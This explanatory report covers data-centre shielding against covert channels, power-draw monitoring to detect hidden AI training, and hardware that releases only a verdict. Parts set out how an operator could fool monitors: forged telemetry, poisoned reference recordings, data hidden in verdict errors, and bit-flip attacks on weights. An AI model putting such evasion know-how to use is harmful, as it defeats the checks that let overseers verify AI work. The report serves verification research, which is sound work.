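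Most of the technical rules are secret, but the NSA has released one, the *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), also known as NSA 94-106. It requires the filters on a shielded room's power lines to weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 100 dB is a factor of ten billion. Testers measure around the doors, air ducts and filters, and the worst reading counts as the result for the whole room. According to Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), an older NSA standard requires only 10 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz, rising to 50 dB at 10 megahertz, and builders typically meet it with foil or conductive cloth.

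The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues applies the stricter rules to AI. It requires shielded rooms with no wireless devices and "dedicated power conditioning" to prevent leaks through the power line. Racks that process the most valuable models also need their own shields, rated at 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz.

The rooms follow ICD 705, the US rules for secure intelligence facilities. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* points out that following those rules does not by itself secure a room against radio leaks, because the rules often rely on distance. NSA 94-106 requires shielding on all six sides, with special doors and filters. This is hard to do around an AI rack, which needs a lot of cooling air, thick power cables and many optical fibres. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether racks need the full 100 dB of attenuation.

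### A data centre whose owner may cheat

MIRI designed its version for an international agreement on AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the larger system it belongs to. In that system, inspectors tap the network cables and recompute some of the work to check that the chips did what the owner declared. This check fails if the owner can get data past the taps. MIRI calls the ways around the taps side channels, but they are covert channels, because an owner who used them would be sending data on purpose.

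The owner may be a government that can hide transmitters inside its servers. But it must never get caught, whereas an ordinary thief can keep trying. MIRI therefore relies on several layers of detection, any of which might expose the owner.

MIRI's survey lists many possible leakage routes besides radio. The rates it gives come from separate laboratory experiments or MIRI's own estimates, not from data centres.

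| Route | Possible rate | Proposed barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kb/s close up, 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure and jamming |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kb/s at 0.7 m | Metal enclosure and sensors |
| Vibration through steel | 17 Mb/s through 6 cm | Air between racks, soft mounts underneath |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s | Grounded water tank |
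| Electrical signals in power cables | Several Mb/s with hidden hardware, 1 kb/s with software alone | Filters and added noise |

Some of the barriers are simple. Inside the tank, the cooling water would fall through open air, which would interrupt sound travelling along the water. The tank would be transparent, so nobody could hide a cable in it. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

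The tapped cables could also carry hidden messages, for example in the timing of packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that would erase timing signals, analogue signals and messages hidden in packet headers.

### How much a noisy channel can carry

The Shannon–Hartley law gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data through a channel with random noise:

*C* = *B* · log₂(1 + SNR)

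*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies in use) in hertz, and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. More bandwidth lets the sender send more separate pulses each second. Less noise lets the receiver distinguish more strength levels in each pulse. When signal and noise are equally strong, the logarithm is 1, and a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz can carry at most 1 gigabit per second.

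MIRI works through two targets. The first is to hold the capacity to 1% of the bandwidth:

SNR = 2^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.007

The signal then has to be about 144 times weaker than the noise, or 22 dB below it. But 1% of 1 gigahertz is still 10 megabits per second. The second target is 1 kilobit per second over the same gigahertz, a millionth of the bandwidth:

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

This puts the signal about 1.4 million times (62 dB) below the noise. No encoding can exceed these limits, and real equipment falls short of them.

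A shield alone may not be enough against a deliberate sender. Suppose someone hides a 1-milliwatt transmitter behind a 100 dB shield, and a receiver outside catches everything that gets through. If the only noise is thermal noise at room temperature, a gigahertz of bandwidth could in theory still carry about 36 megabits per second. An accidental emission of one nanowatt, a million times weaker, could carry only about 36 bits per second through the same shield.

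### Walls, noise and inspections

The proposed enclosure surrounds a pod, a group of eight Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs each. It covers at least five sides, and more sheet metal separates the racks. A millimetre of steel absorbs radio waves at 800 megahertz almost completely, so leakage depends much more on the openings than on the walls. Cables, air and water would pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Steel for the whole enclosure costs only $310 to $445 before fabrication.

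Jammers inside the enclosure fill the relevant frequencies with noise that the owner can't predict. The inspector controls both the jammers and the sensors, so a sensor can subtract the noise and pick up any signal hidden beneath it. MIRI cites ordinary radios that have cancelled noise this way by 39 dB, which leaves about 1/8,000 of the noise power. The jammer can also pause briefly without warning while the sensor checks for a signal. Either way, the owner has to keep any transmission very weak to avoid detection.

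MIRI combines these layers in one formula:

*C* ≤ *B* · log₂(1 + *aP*/*J*)

*P* is the strongest signal the owner can risk, *a* is the fraction that gets through the shield, and *J* is the power of the jamming. If the sensors force the owner to stay 30 dB below the jammer, a 32 dB shield would be enough to reach the 62 dB target.

Jamming inside the enclosure works against a signal entering it or passing from rack to rack, because the jamming reaches the receiver at full strength. It works less well against an outgoing signal, because the wall weakens the jamming as much as the signal and the ratio between them stays the same. The shield starts to help only when the jamming that gets through is weaker than the receiver's other noise. The owner would use outgoing signals to get results out, so a prototype would need to test this direction first.

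Inspectors would also look for hidden hardware. If a fraction *p* of the racks contain some, and inspectors take apart *n* racks at random without missing anything, their chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Destructively inspecting ten racks has a 65% chance of finding at least one affected rack if a tenth of all racks are affected, but less than a 10% chance if only one in a hundred is. At the lower rate, a 95% chance would require destroying 299 racks, which would cost about $1.2 billion at MIRI's price of $4 million each. X-rays and visual checks are much cheaper but can miss a device buried inside another component. MIRI isn't sure whether inspectors or cheaters would have the advantage.

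### Why slow changes in power get through

A power filter has to let through the mains current, which alternates at about 60 hertz in the US, while blocking faster signals. MIRI says a filter wastes too much power unless it lets through frequencies up to at least ten times the mains frequency. Commercial filters made to TEMPEST standards usually let through signals in the kilohertz range. Even the NSA specification sets no figure for filters below 1 kilohertz.

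Much of what a model does is slower than that. In ModelSpy's tests, a typical layer lasted about 8 milliseconds, or about 125 layers a second. A server's power supply smooths out some of the resulting changes in current, but a filter on the cable can't separate the rest from ordinary demand for electricity. Removing the rest would require energy storage, such as a battery that feeds the racks while drawing a steady current from the grid. The power conditioning that Thiergart and colleagues require might do this, but they don't say how slow a change it has to hide. An inspector's power meter would pick up the same slow changes.

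A deliberate sender could transmit more data over these frequencies. MIRI estimates that a 10-kilohertz gap in a filter can carry 10 kilobits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 67 kilobits per second if it is 100 times stronger. A pod has 64 power cables, so the total would be between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. MIRI proposes adding noise to each cable to cut its capacity to tens of bits per second. Even at 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables could together carry 3.2 kilobits per second, which is most of the total the design allows.

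Low-frequency magnetic fields also pass through metal walls. MIRI cites an experiment that sent 40 bits per second out of a Faraday cage (a closed metal shield) to a receiver 1.5 metres away, just by varying a processor's workload. The design includes no defence against such signals because their low frequencies limit how much data they can carry.

### An untested estimate of the cost

MIRI estimates the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the pod's eight racks. The estimate assumes mass production for data centres worldwide and excludes guards and inspections. The range is wide mainly because of the power filters, which manufacturers now make to order and largely by hand. For the lower figure, MIRI priced the main components of a filter and doubled the total to cover assembly and testing.

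The design comes from three weeks of desk research. Nobody has built a prototype, and MIRI expects that countries would want to build one and try to defeat it before relying on it. Cankaya, who wrote both papers, says that jamming combined with listening still needs a hardware demonstration. Cankaya also considers TEMPEST-grade rooms unsuitable for mass deployment, so they aren't an easy fallback for the cheaper design if the jamming works poorly. The estimate suggests that the cost of materials wouldn't be the main obstacle, since even ten times the upper figure would be less than 5% of the cost of the racks.

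### Are a few kilobits per second harmless?

MIRI argues that a trickle of data is of little use to a cheater. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more than a few kilobits per second. Stealing weights this way would also be slow. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, at 5 kilobits per second, the transfer would take

(70 × 10⁹ × 8) / 5,000 = 112 million seconds

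or about three and a half years. But the same rate carries 54 megabytes a day, and many secrets are much smaller than a set of weights.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 5 kb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
| Description of an architecture | 2 kilobytes | 3 seconds |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 2.2 kilobytes | 3.5 seconds |
| Small LoRA adapter with 524,000 weights | 1 megabyte | 28 minutes |
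| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |

A decryption key can be worth as much as the weights to a thief who already has an encrypted copy. Thiergart and colleagues use the same argument about size when they cap the data leaving the rooms that hold weights, but they note that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave. Otherwise, organisations need other controls.

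MIRI's limit also applies to each rack or pod, and a large site has many. If 100 pods held the same model and each sent out a different hundredth of it at 5 kilobits per second, the whole transfer would take 13 days.

The premise looks weakest when the owner secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect. The weights are already in place, so only prompts and answers have to get past the taps. At 17.6 bits per token, a link of 5 kilobits per second can carry about 280 tokens a second, or more with compression. MIRI calls such a link "borderline useless" for secret inference spread across several sites or pods, but one pod can hold even the largest models. Inspectors might still catch the owner by comparing the work the chips could have done with the work declared. Cankaya lists what a cheater could achieve at a given data rate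 as an open question.

Cankaya keeps the kilobit target for the owner's servers but rejects it for the inspectors' computers, which would process the owner's weights and customer data and where a leak of even a few bits could matter. These computers might fill only three racks, so the owner could afford much stricter protection for them.

### When nobody is sending on purpose

The Shannon–Hartley theorem also limits accidental leaks. A chip's stray emissions can't carry more information than a purpose-built transmitter could send through the same channel, and they usually carry much less because the secret isn't encoded to withstand noise.

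*Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) uses this limit to work out the fewest measurements an attack could need. A single noisy reading carries at most

½ · log₂(1 + SNR) bits

This formula applies the same law to one reading instead of one second, since a channel with bandwidth *B* allows 2*B* independent readings a second. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.06, as on the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, a reading carries at most 0.042 bits, so an attacker would need at least 190 readings to be sure of an 8-bit weight. When the signal is this weak, each 10 dB of shielding raises the minimum about tenfold. Real attacks need many more readings than the minimum. For masked chips, the minimum is too low to be useful, because the formula includes information that the random shares hide from the attacker.

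Capacity can also make an accidental leak look less serious than it is. It measures how fast someone can send complete messages reliably, but an eavesdropper may gain from a guess that is only slightly better than chance. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, therefore prefer a measure based on how much the leak improves the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. Suppose a device leaks one secret bit, and noise flips it 40% of the time. The attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. The capacity is only 0.03 bits, while maximal leakage gives

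log₂(0.6 / 0.5) ≈ 0.26 bits

or about nine times as much. A limit that makes a covert channel useless to its sender may therefore still leave an eavesdropper with a worthwhile advantage.

MIRI's inspections and sensors would do little against an eavesdropper. They are meant to detect hardware or signals that shouldn't be there, but accidental leaks come from legitimate chips working normally. The listener doesn't have to transmit anything or touch the racks, which lowers the risk of detection. The Congressional Research Service memo cites this as a reason a foreign intelligence service might prefer such an attack. The owner would have to rely on shields, filters, noise and control over who gets close.

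Even a modest 20 dB shield weakens a radio wave as much as moving ten times farther away in open space, so it would reduce ModelSpy's range from six metres to about 60 centimetres.

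## What a GPU's power draw tells an outside inspector

Shields and filters keep a data centre's signals from outsiders, but an inspector may want some of those signals as evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they can't check that others are doing the same. Domestic rules raise a similar problem. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Checking such a rule takes evidence of what the chips did, and an operator who has broken it has a strong incentive to falsify that evidence.

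### Readings the operator can't forge

Nvidia's GPUs already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and activity through a software library called NVML. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to tell training from other work. Its classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of GPU when nobody was trying to hide anything.

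The readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say their method depends on tamper-resistant hardware that protects and signs the readings. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, such hardware doesn't exist yet.

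An external sensor's readings never pass through the operator's chips or software, so the operator can't falsify them without tampering with the sensor. The operator can still change what the GPU does.

How much an inspector can learn from power draw depends on where the sensor sits. The site's grid connection is the easiest place to measure, but a reading there reveals little. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 GPUs draws about 10 megawatts, and notes that a load of that size doesn't identify the site as an AI data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes power measurements among its checks on chip use but expects readings from a site's perimeter to give only "some clues". Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need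 a sensor for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### A current probe on one H200

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor in the closest of these positions. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the magnetic field around a wire, to the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200 data-centre GPU. The coil doesn't respond to steady current, so it recorded changes in current, not total power. They sampled its output about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time.

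The team made 930 recordings. Of these, 680 came from seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from twenty-five non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices and sitting idle.

Each recording was summarised in 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, first classified whether the GPU was doing AI work. If it was, a second forest classified the work as training or inference. On AI models left out of the forests' training data, the answer was right for 97% of recordings, whereas always answering "training" would have been right for 55%.

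At least 98% of the signal's power was below 20 kilohertz in every phase of the work. When the team kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 94.6%, so an inspector could use much slower recording equipment. The phases of the work differed most below 200 hertz, which is slow enough to pass through the power filters in MIRI's rack design.

The evidence comes from a single GPU, and the inference recordings contain only repeated passes over prompts, whereas a real service also generates tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp, like Rahman and Tajdari, also tested operators' attempts to disguise training, and found that detection still worked well in most tests but much less well in a few.

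### Why training and inference look different

A training step has three phases. The forward pass runs the model on some text, just as inference does. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer update applies the changes to the weights.

The first two phases keep the GPU's multipliers busy. In an ordinary model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and about twice that on the backward pass, making six operations in all. Most of the models that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded processed eight passages of 512 tokens at a time, so each step involved about

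6 × 8 × 512 ≈ 24,600 operations per weight

before the update. The update itself needs only around ten operations per weight, but the GPU still has to fetch every weight and its correction from memory and write the result back. The multipliers spend most of this time waiting, so fewer transistors switch and the current drops. The probe picks this up as a short, quiet dip at the end of each step. Inference has no update and so no such dip.

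Token generation also leaves the multipliers idle while the GPU rereads the weights from memory for each new token. But these idle periods recur throughout generation, without the long bursts of arithmetic that come before an update in training.

Rahman and Tajdari also consider energy, pointing out that training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on them because of the backward pass, and that an operator can't avoid this without giving up the training. This only helps an inspector who knows how many tokens the GPU processed. Otherwise, the pattern of power draw over time is more useful than the total energy used.

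When many GPUs train one model, their power draw also has a slower rhythm, because about once a second they all compute at the same time, then exchange results and wait for the slowest. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a whole-facility power meter that searches for the training rhythm. With at least two readings a second, the simulated meter detected 96% or more of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An inspector who acted separately on each of a day's 288 recordings would get about three false alarms. The paper shows that combining recordings over a day can greatly reduce that number.

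The team did not use a real data centre, and they had to build their own model of how power varies during inference. A single GPU is also a poor substitute for a full cluster. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts. Nor does a rhythm prove that training is taking place, because other repetitive jobs can produce one, and the A100's own power management added a slow oscillation whenever its load varied.

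### Checking a GPU against its declared work

An inspector can check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this approach with a coil on an H200. The operator declares every kind of work the GPU will do, the inspector records examples of each, and a detector later flags anything that differs from them. Unlike a classifier, the detector needs no examples of forbidden work.

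Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle, all with one small model of 168 million parameters. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual five-second window ends up on its own after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for flagging a window, so that 5% of their windows exceeded it. An alarm required three flagged windows out of five consecutive ones.

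On the test day, the detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also detected all 188 scored periods of undeclared training that day, with a median delay of three seconds.

The false-alarm figure is less impressive than it looks. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that time. It spent the remaining 28.5 minutes generating tokens, and it processed no prompts as declared work that day. Half an hour without an alarm doesn't show much. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is

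P = e^(−0.475*λ*)

This falls to 5% only when *λ* reaches 6.3, so the true rate on a busy GPU could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 GPUs.

An alarm means only that the work doesn't resemble anything in the declaration, which may have an innocent explanation. Undeclared non-AI jobs, for example, kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

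#### When the reference recording is wrong

The method needs two sets of recordings, one to train the detector on declared work and one to set its threshold. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, where the detector flags permitted work, from silent ones, where it misses forbidden work.

Leaving a type of work out of both sets makes the detector fail in a way the inspector can see at once. When both sets contained only token generation, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle, which made it useless.

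Leaving idle recordings out of only the first set is worse. With token generation alone in both sets, the threshold was 0.569. Kimpson then added idle recordings to the second set. The detector had not learned from any idle recordings, so it gave them high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786. Nearly all training scored below that, and the detector missed all 188 periods of undeclared training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it looked as if it was working perfectly.

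This can happen without cheating, but a dishonest operator could cause a similar failure by running training while the reference recordings are made. The inspector therefore has to control what the GPU does during those recordings. Periodically running known training to check that the alarm goes off also helps, and would have exposed the fault in the example above immediately. The test is incomplete because a detector can detect obvious training and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

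The recordings also have to cover more than one day. A reference that Kimpson built from a few minutes of token generation on one day flagged 29% of token generation from other days. A commercial service with many models and changing demand would need a much larger reference, and nobody has measured how quickly it would grow.

A classifier can also be unreliable on unfamiliar work. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings, using slightly fewer measurements of each, and tested it on the new recordings. One version labelled only 2.4% of prompt processing as training. Another, fitted with extra examples meant to make it harder to fool, labelled all of it that way, and an inspector could not have told from either version which result to expect.

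### The amount of computing is harder to check

A rule such as the 10²⁶ threshold concerns how much computing an operator does. Power seems like a natural measure, since every operation takes energy. If a GPU performs *C* operations at an average energy of *r* each, the energy it uses is

*E* = *rC* + *E*₀

where *E*₀ covers overheads such as idle power. An inspector who measures *E* also has to know *r*, and *r* varies widely. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements on an A100, it ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to make many transistors switch. The same energy reading can therefore fit very different amounts of work.

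Even if an inspector knows the number format of the declared work, a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work. In the worst case, the hidden work is calculated to be at most 1.16 times the number of operations the GPU could perform in that format at full speed. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. This upper limit is cautious, but experiments put the true worst case at no less than 0.41 times the same full-speed number.

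The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work, knows the GPU's clock speed and can make strong assumptions about what any hidden work would be. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. Rerunning the work would also require the operator to share the model and its inputs, the things it most wants to protect.

### The same readings can identify a model

Rahman and Tajdari call the GPU's own readings "privacy-preserving" because they reveal nothing directly about the weights, training data or settings. But *Energon*, the study whose laptop traces rose in steps, used two of the same nine readings, power and temperature, to identify the model a GPU was running.

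The main experiments used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. The researchers took about seven readings a second for 120 seconds while a model ran, using only an ordinary user's permissions. They collected 100 traces for each model, letting the GPU cool to 28°C before each one, and trained a neural network on 80 of them. The table shows how well the network did on the other 20. Attention heads are the parallel units in a transformer layer that calculate how relevant tokens are to each other.

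| What the network had to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Family of a published language model | 4 | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Which model within the T5 family | 4 | 100% |
| Which model within the Meta family | 2 | 100% |
| Family of a published vision model | 4 | 85% on average, 91% at best |
| Number of attention heads in a custom model | 4 | 100% |
| Number of layers in a custom model with 16 heads | 4 | 96% |

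Running other workloads on the GPU made little difference to the network's accuracy. With a large matrix multiplication running at the same time, it still identified the right language family 89% of the time on average.

To get these results, though, the network only had to choose from a short list of models it had already seen. Half of the published language models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. The T5 models also differ greatly in size, which makes them easy to tell apart by power. A company's unpublished design wouldn't be on the list, and *Energon* doesn't test whether the method could work out an unfamiliar design. As with ModelSpy, an attacker might still learn which public model a company started from.

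Nvidia told the researchers that operators should turn these readings off for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs shared between customers. It is also reviewing how much it can safely expose. Operators who followed this advice to protect customers would remove the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's inspector needs.

### What an inspector's sensor might give away

*Energon* used readings from inside the GPU. No published test shows that an inspector's external probe would reveal a model in the same way, but there are good reasons to expect that one would. The strongest is that Maia and colleagues recovered the layers of small networks with a cheap magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable, almost exactly where Gargiulo and Kulp put their coil.

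| Measurement | What it tells the inspector | What else it may reveal | Evidence for the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own power and temperature readings | Whether the GPU is training, when combined with other readings | Which known model is running | Measured on an A40 |
| Current in the GPU's power cable | Training, inference or other work; whether the work matches the declaration | Types and sizes of layers | Measured with small networks on older GPUs; inferred for large language models |
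| Power of a whole facility | Whether a large training run is under way (in simulation) | How long a training step takes; when runs start, stop or fail | Inferred |

Slowing the probe down probably wouldn't solve the problem. A rate of 38,000 readings a second was enough to recognise training, but ModelSpy identified layers from radio waves at just over a quarter of that rate. The signals differ, but both follow the GPU's activity. *Energon* could still tell known models apart at seven readings a second.

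Even a meter for the whole building might reveal how long each training step takes, which a competitor would like to know. That time depends on the size of the model, how much text it processes at once and how the operator divides the work between GPUs. A competitor couldn't work out all three from the step time alone, but it could help one who already knows some of them to estimate the rest.

The weights are probably much safer, for the same reason they are when an observer measures a sealed module's power cable, but nobody has tried to recover them from an inspector's recordings of an H200.

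To check declared work against a GPU's power draw, the inspector has to build a library of recordings, each labelled with the work that produced it. This library may be a bigger risk than the live measurements, because someone who wanted to identify a company's models from their power draw would need the same kind of library to train a classifier. Without the inspector's copy, they would normally have to buy the hardware and guess which models to run on it.

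Another team could test part of this using the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp have published from seventeen known models. The team could check how often a classifier correctly identifies the model as well as the task. A high score would show that the inspector's own data can identify known models, but not that they reveal the design of an unfamiliar one.

Baker and colleagues also worry that a country might build hidden spying or sabotage functions into the sensors. They suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, scan the sensors and take apart a random sample. Inspectors could read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. These precautions would make it harder to add secret functions or smuggle data out, but the inspector would still see everything the sensor is supposed to record.

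The inspector may not need to see the full recording. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reduces about 50 million readings to 30 numbers before it makes a decision, and Kimpson's detector uses 25. A sensor could calculate these numbers and delete the recording. Nobody has tested whether the numbers alone would still identify the model. An operator might prefer a device that keeps the numbers inside protected hardware too and releases only the final answer.

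## Keeping an inspector's measurements inside trusted hardware

An inspector checking whether a GPU is training a model needs only a yes or no, but the recording used to decide may also reveal what kind of model it is. Several groups have proposed taking and analysing the measurement inside protected hardware that releases only an agreed result. This idea can be called observation isolation or, more fully, hardware-rooted observation isolation, a descriptive label that appears to have no standard definition.

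The argument for it has four steps:

1. Some observation of AI hardware is legitimate, because a law or treaty requires it or because the owner wants it.
2. The raw signal contains more than the observer needs.
3. Software that either side runs can't protect the excess. An owner can falsify readings that pass through its software, and an inspector can copy readings that pass through theirs.
4. Measurement and analysis should therefore happen in hardware that both sides can check, and that hardware should release only the agreed result.

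The argument is strongest between rival states. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a regulator within one country can often rely on a go-between such as a cloud provider. They doubt that rival states would trust anyone with such a detailed view of their AI programmes. The argument's weakest point is the assumption in its last step that both sides can check the hardware.

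### Information barriers for warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a measurement that proves a warhead is genuine can also reveal its design. Their usual solution is an information barrier, which *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes as an automated system that processes the sensitive data but displays only "valid object" or "invalid object". Cankaya cites two examples: CIVET, which runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS, which uses custom hardware for one specific comparison.

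An information barrier still has to hold the secret while it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that a full spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove it reveals nothing sensitive. The researchers therefore built equipment that only counts neutrons arriving within set time windows and never records a spectrum. No part of the signal path is digital or programmable. The 2016 system avoids the problem more completely by confirming that two objects are identical without acquiring data about either.

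An inspector's power sensor could also collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp could still recognise training at 38,000 readings a second, so a simple analogue filter could remove the faster signals before anything records them. Nobody could then recover that detail, even by taking over the device. But a filter wouldn't remove the slower changes that may reveal a model's layers, so the device's readings would still need protection.

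### How much a verdict can carry

Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings contains about 50 million samples. A verdict with three possible values, such as "training", "inference" and "other", carries at most

log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits

A day has 17,280 five-second windows, so one verdict per window adds up to about 27 kilobits a day. At one byte per sample, a day's recordings would take up 864 gigabytes.

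The limit matters most if someone has subverted the measuring device and is using its verdicts to leak secrets. The table shows how long this would take for one GPU and for a site where 10,000 devices each send a different part of the same secret.

| Secret | Approximate size | Verdicts from one GPU | Verdicts from 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 14 minutes | 5 seconds |
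| Description of an architecture | 2 kilobytes | 14 hours | 10 seconds |
| Small LoRA adapter | 1 megabyte | 10 months | 42 minutes |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 gigabytes | 56,000 years | 5.6 years |

A sensor on a power cable probably couldn't pick up most of these secrets, but a monitor that can read the GPU's memory could. Frequent verdicts from every GPU are therefore riskier than they seem. One combined verdict per day for the whole site would carry only 1.6 bits, however many GPUs it covered, but the inspector would learn less from it about where and when a violation happened.

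An owner can reduce the risk further by checking verdicts before they leave. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party monitor what the devices send and physically limit how much. An honest owner already knows whether a GPU was training, so it could spot the wrong verdicts a device would have to give to send a message through them.

The device could hide those wrong answers among ordinary errors, though. Suppose it gives yes-or-no verdicts and the owner expects 3% of them to be wrong. By choosing which ones to get wrong, the device can send up to

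−0.03 · log₂(0.03) − 0.97 · log₂(0.97) ≈ 0.19 bits

per verdict, or about 3.4 kilobits a day. That is enough for an encryption key in under two hours. The owner can close this gap by running the same analysis on a copy of the recording, because an honest device's mistakes would then match the owner's exactly.

These figures apply only to the declared output. A device can also leak through the timing of its messages or its own power use and radiation. Even a harmless-looking extra field can carry data, so Cankaya's design leaves out timestamps, whose last digits nobody can check. Some kinds of digital signature can carry data too, because they contain a random number that the signer chooses.

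### BARE-AI: a monitor that exports only its verdict

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed designs of this kind, though it is unrelated to treaties. The design is meant to detect attackers who corrupt a model by flipping bits of its weights in memory. The paper cites an attack in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an image network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

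Counters inside the AI chip record statistics about each layer's output, such as how many values are zero and how widely the rest are spread. A small neural network on the same chip compares these statistics with those from a clean copy of the model and decides whether someone has altered the weights.

BARE-AI never sends the statistics off the chip because they could reveal the model's architecture or its inputs. Only the yes-or-no verdict leaves, optionally with the number of the suspect layer. For a model with 16 layers, adding that number raises the maximum information per verdict from 1 bit to log₂(17), or about 4.1 bits.

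Only trusted firmware can read the raw counters or change the monitor's settings, so whoever can approve that firmware controls the monitor. This is reasonable for a company protecting its own model, but a rival state would have no reason to trust firmware that the chip's owner or maker controls. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't protect against compromised firmware, circuits secretly added during manufacturing, or probes inside the chip.

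The team has not made the chip. They tested detection with software on an ordinary GPU and used chip-design tools to estimate that the hardware would add less than 4% to area, less than 3% to energy and about 10% to the time per inference. Detection accuracy reached 98% on vision models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models, using a combination of three larger classifiers. The overhead estimates are for a small network that would replace those classifiers on the chip and may be less accurate.

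Rahaman and colleagues also have not formally tested the monitor's own power use and radiation, which they leave to future work. They expect its activity to be hard to see in the chip's power use because the counters are small compared with the arithmetic units and memory. That argument is more convincing for a sensor on the power cable than for a near-field probe, which can pick out one part of a chip. The monitor might help someone with a probe, because it computes a summary of every layer.

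### Protecting the reading on its way out

GPUs already count operations and memory transfers, but their users can reset the counters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure meters that users can't reset, and a protected path from each meter to the part of the chip that signs the meter's readings. Some counts would also have to survive a power cut. The chip could save them to permanent memory every hour, and a capacitor could store enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails.

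For the strongest security, the chip would generate its own signing key, so that no copy of the private half existed elsewhere. A registry would hold the public half, which anyone could use to check the signatures. This design protects against someone who steals a list of keys from the factory, but not against a dishonest registry, which could list a fake chip's key.

A signature also can't show that a reading was right when it reached the signing module. For a coil on a power cable, the seal would have to cover the coil, the cable, the electronics that digitise the signal and the processor that analyses it. Otherwise an owner could clamp the coil around the cable of a GPU doing permitted work.

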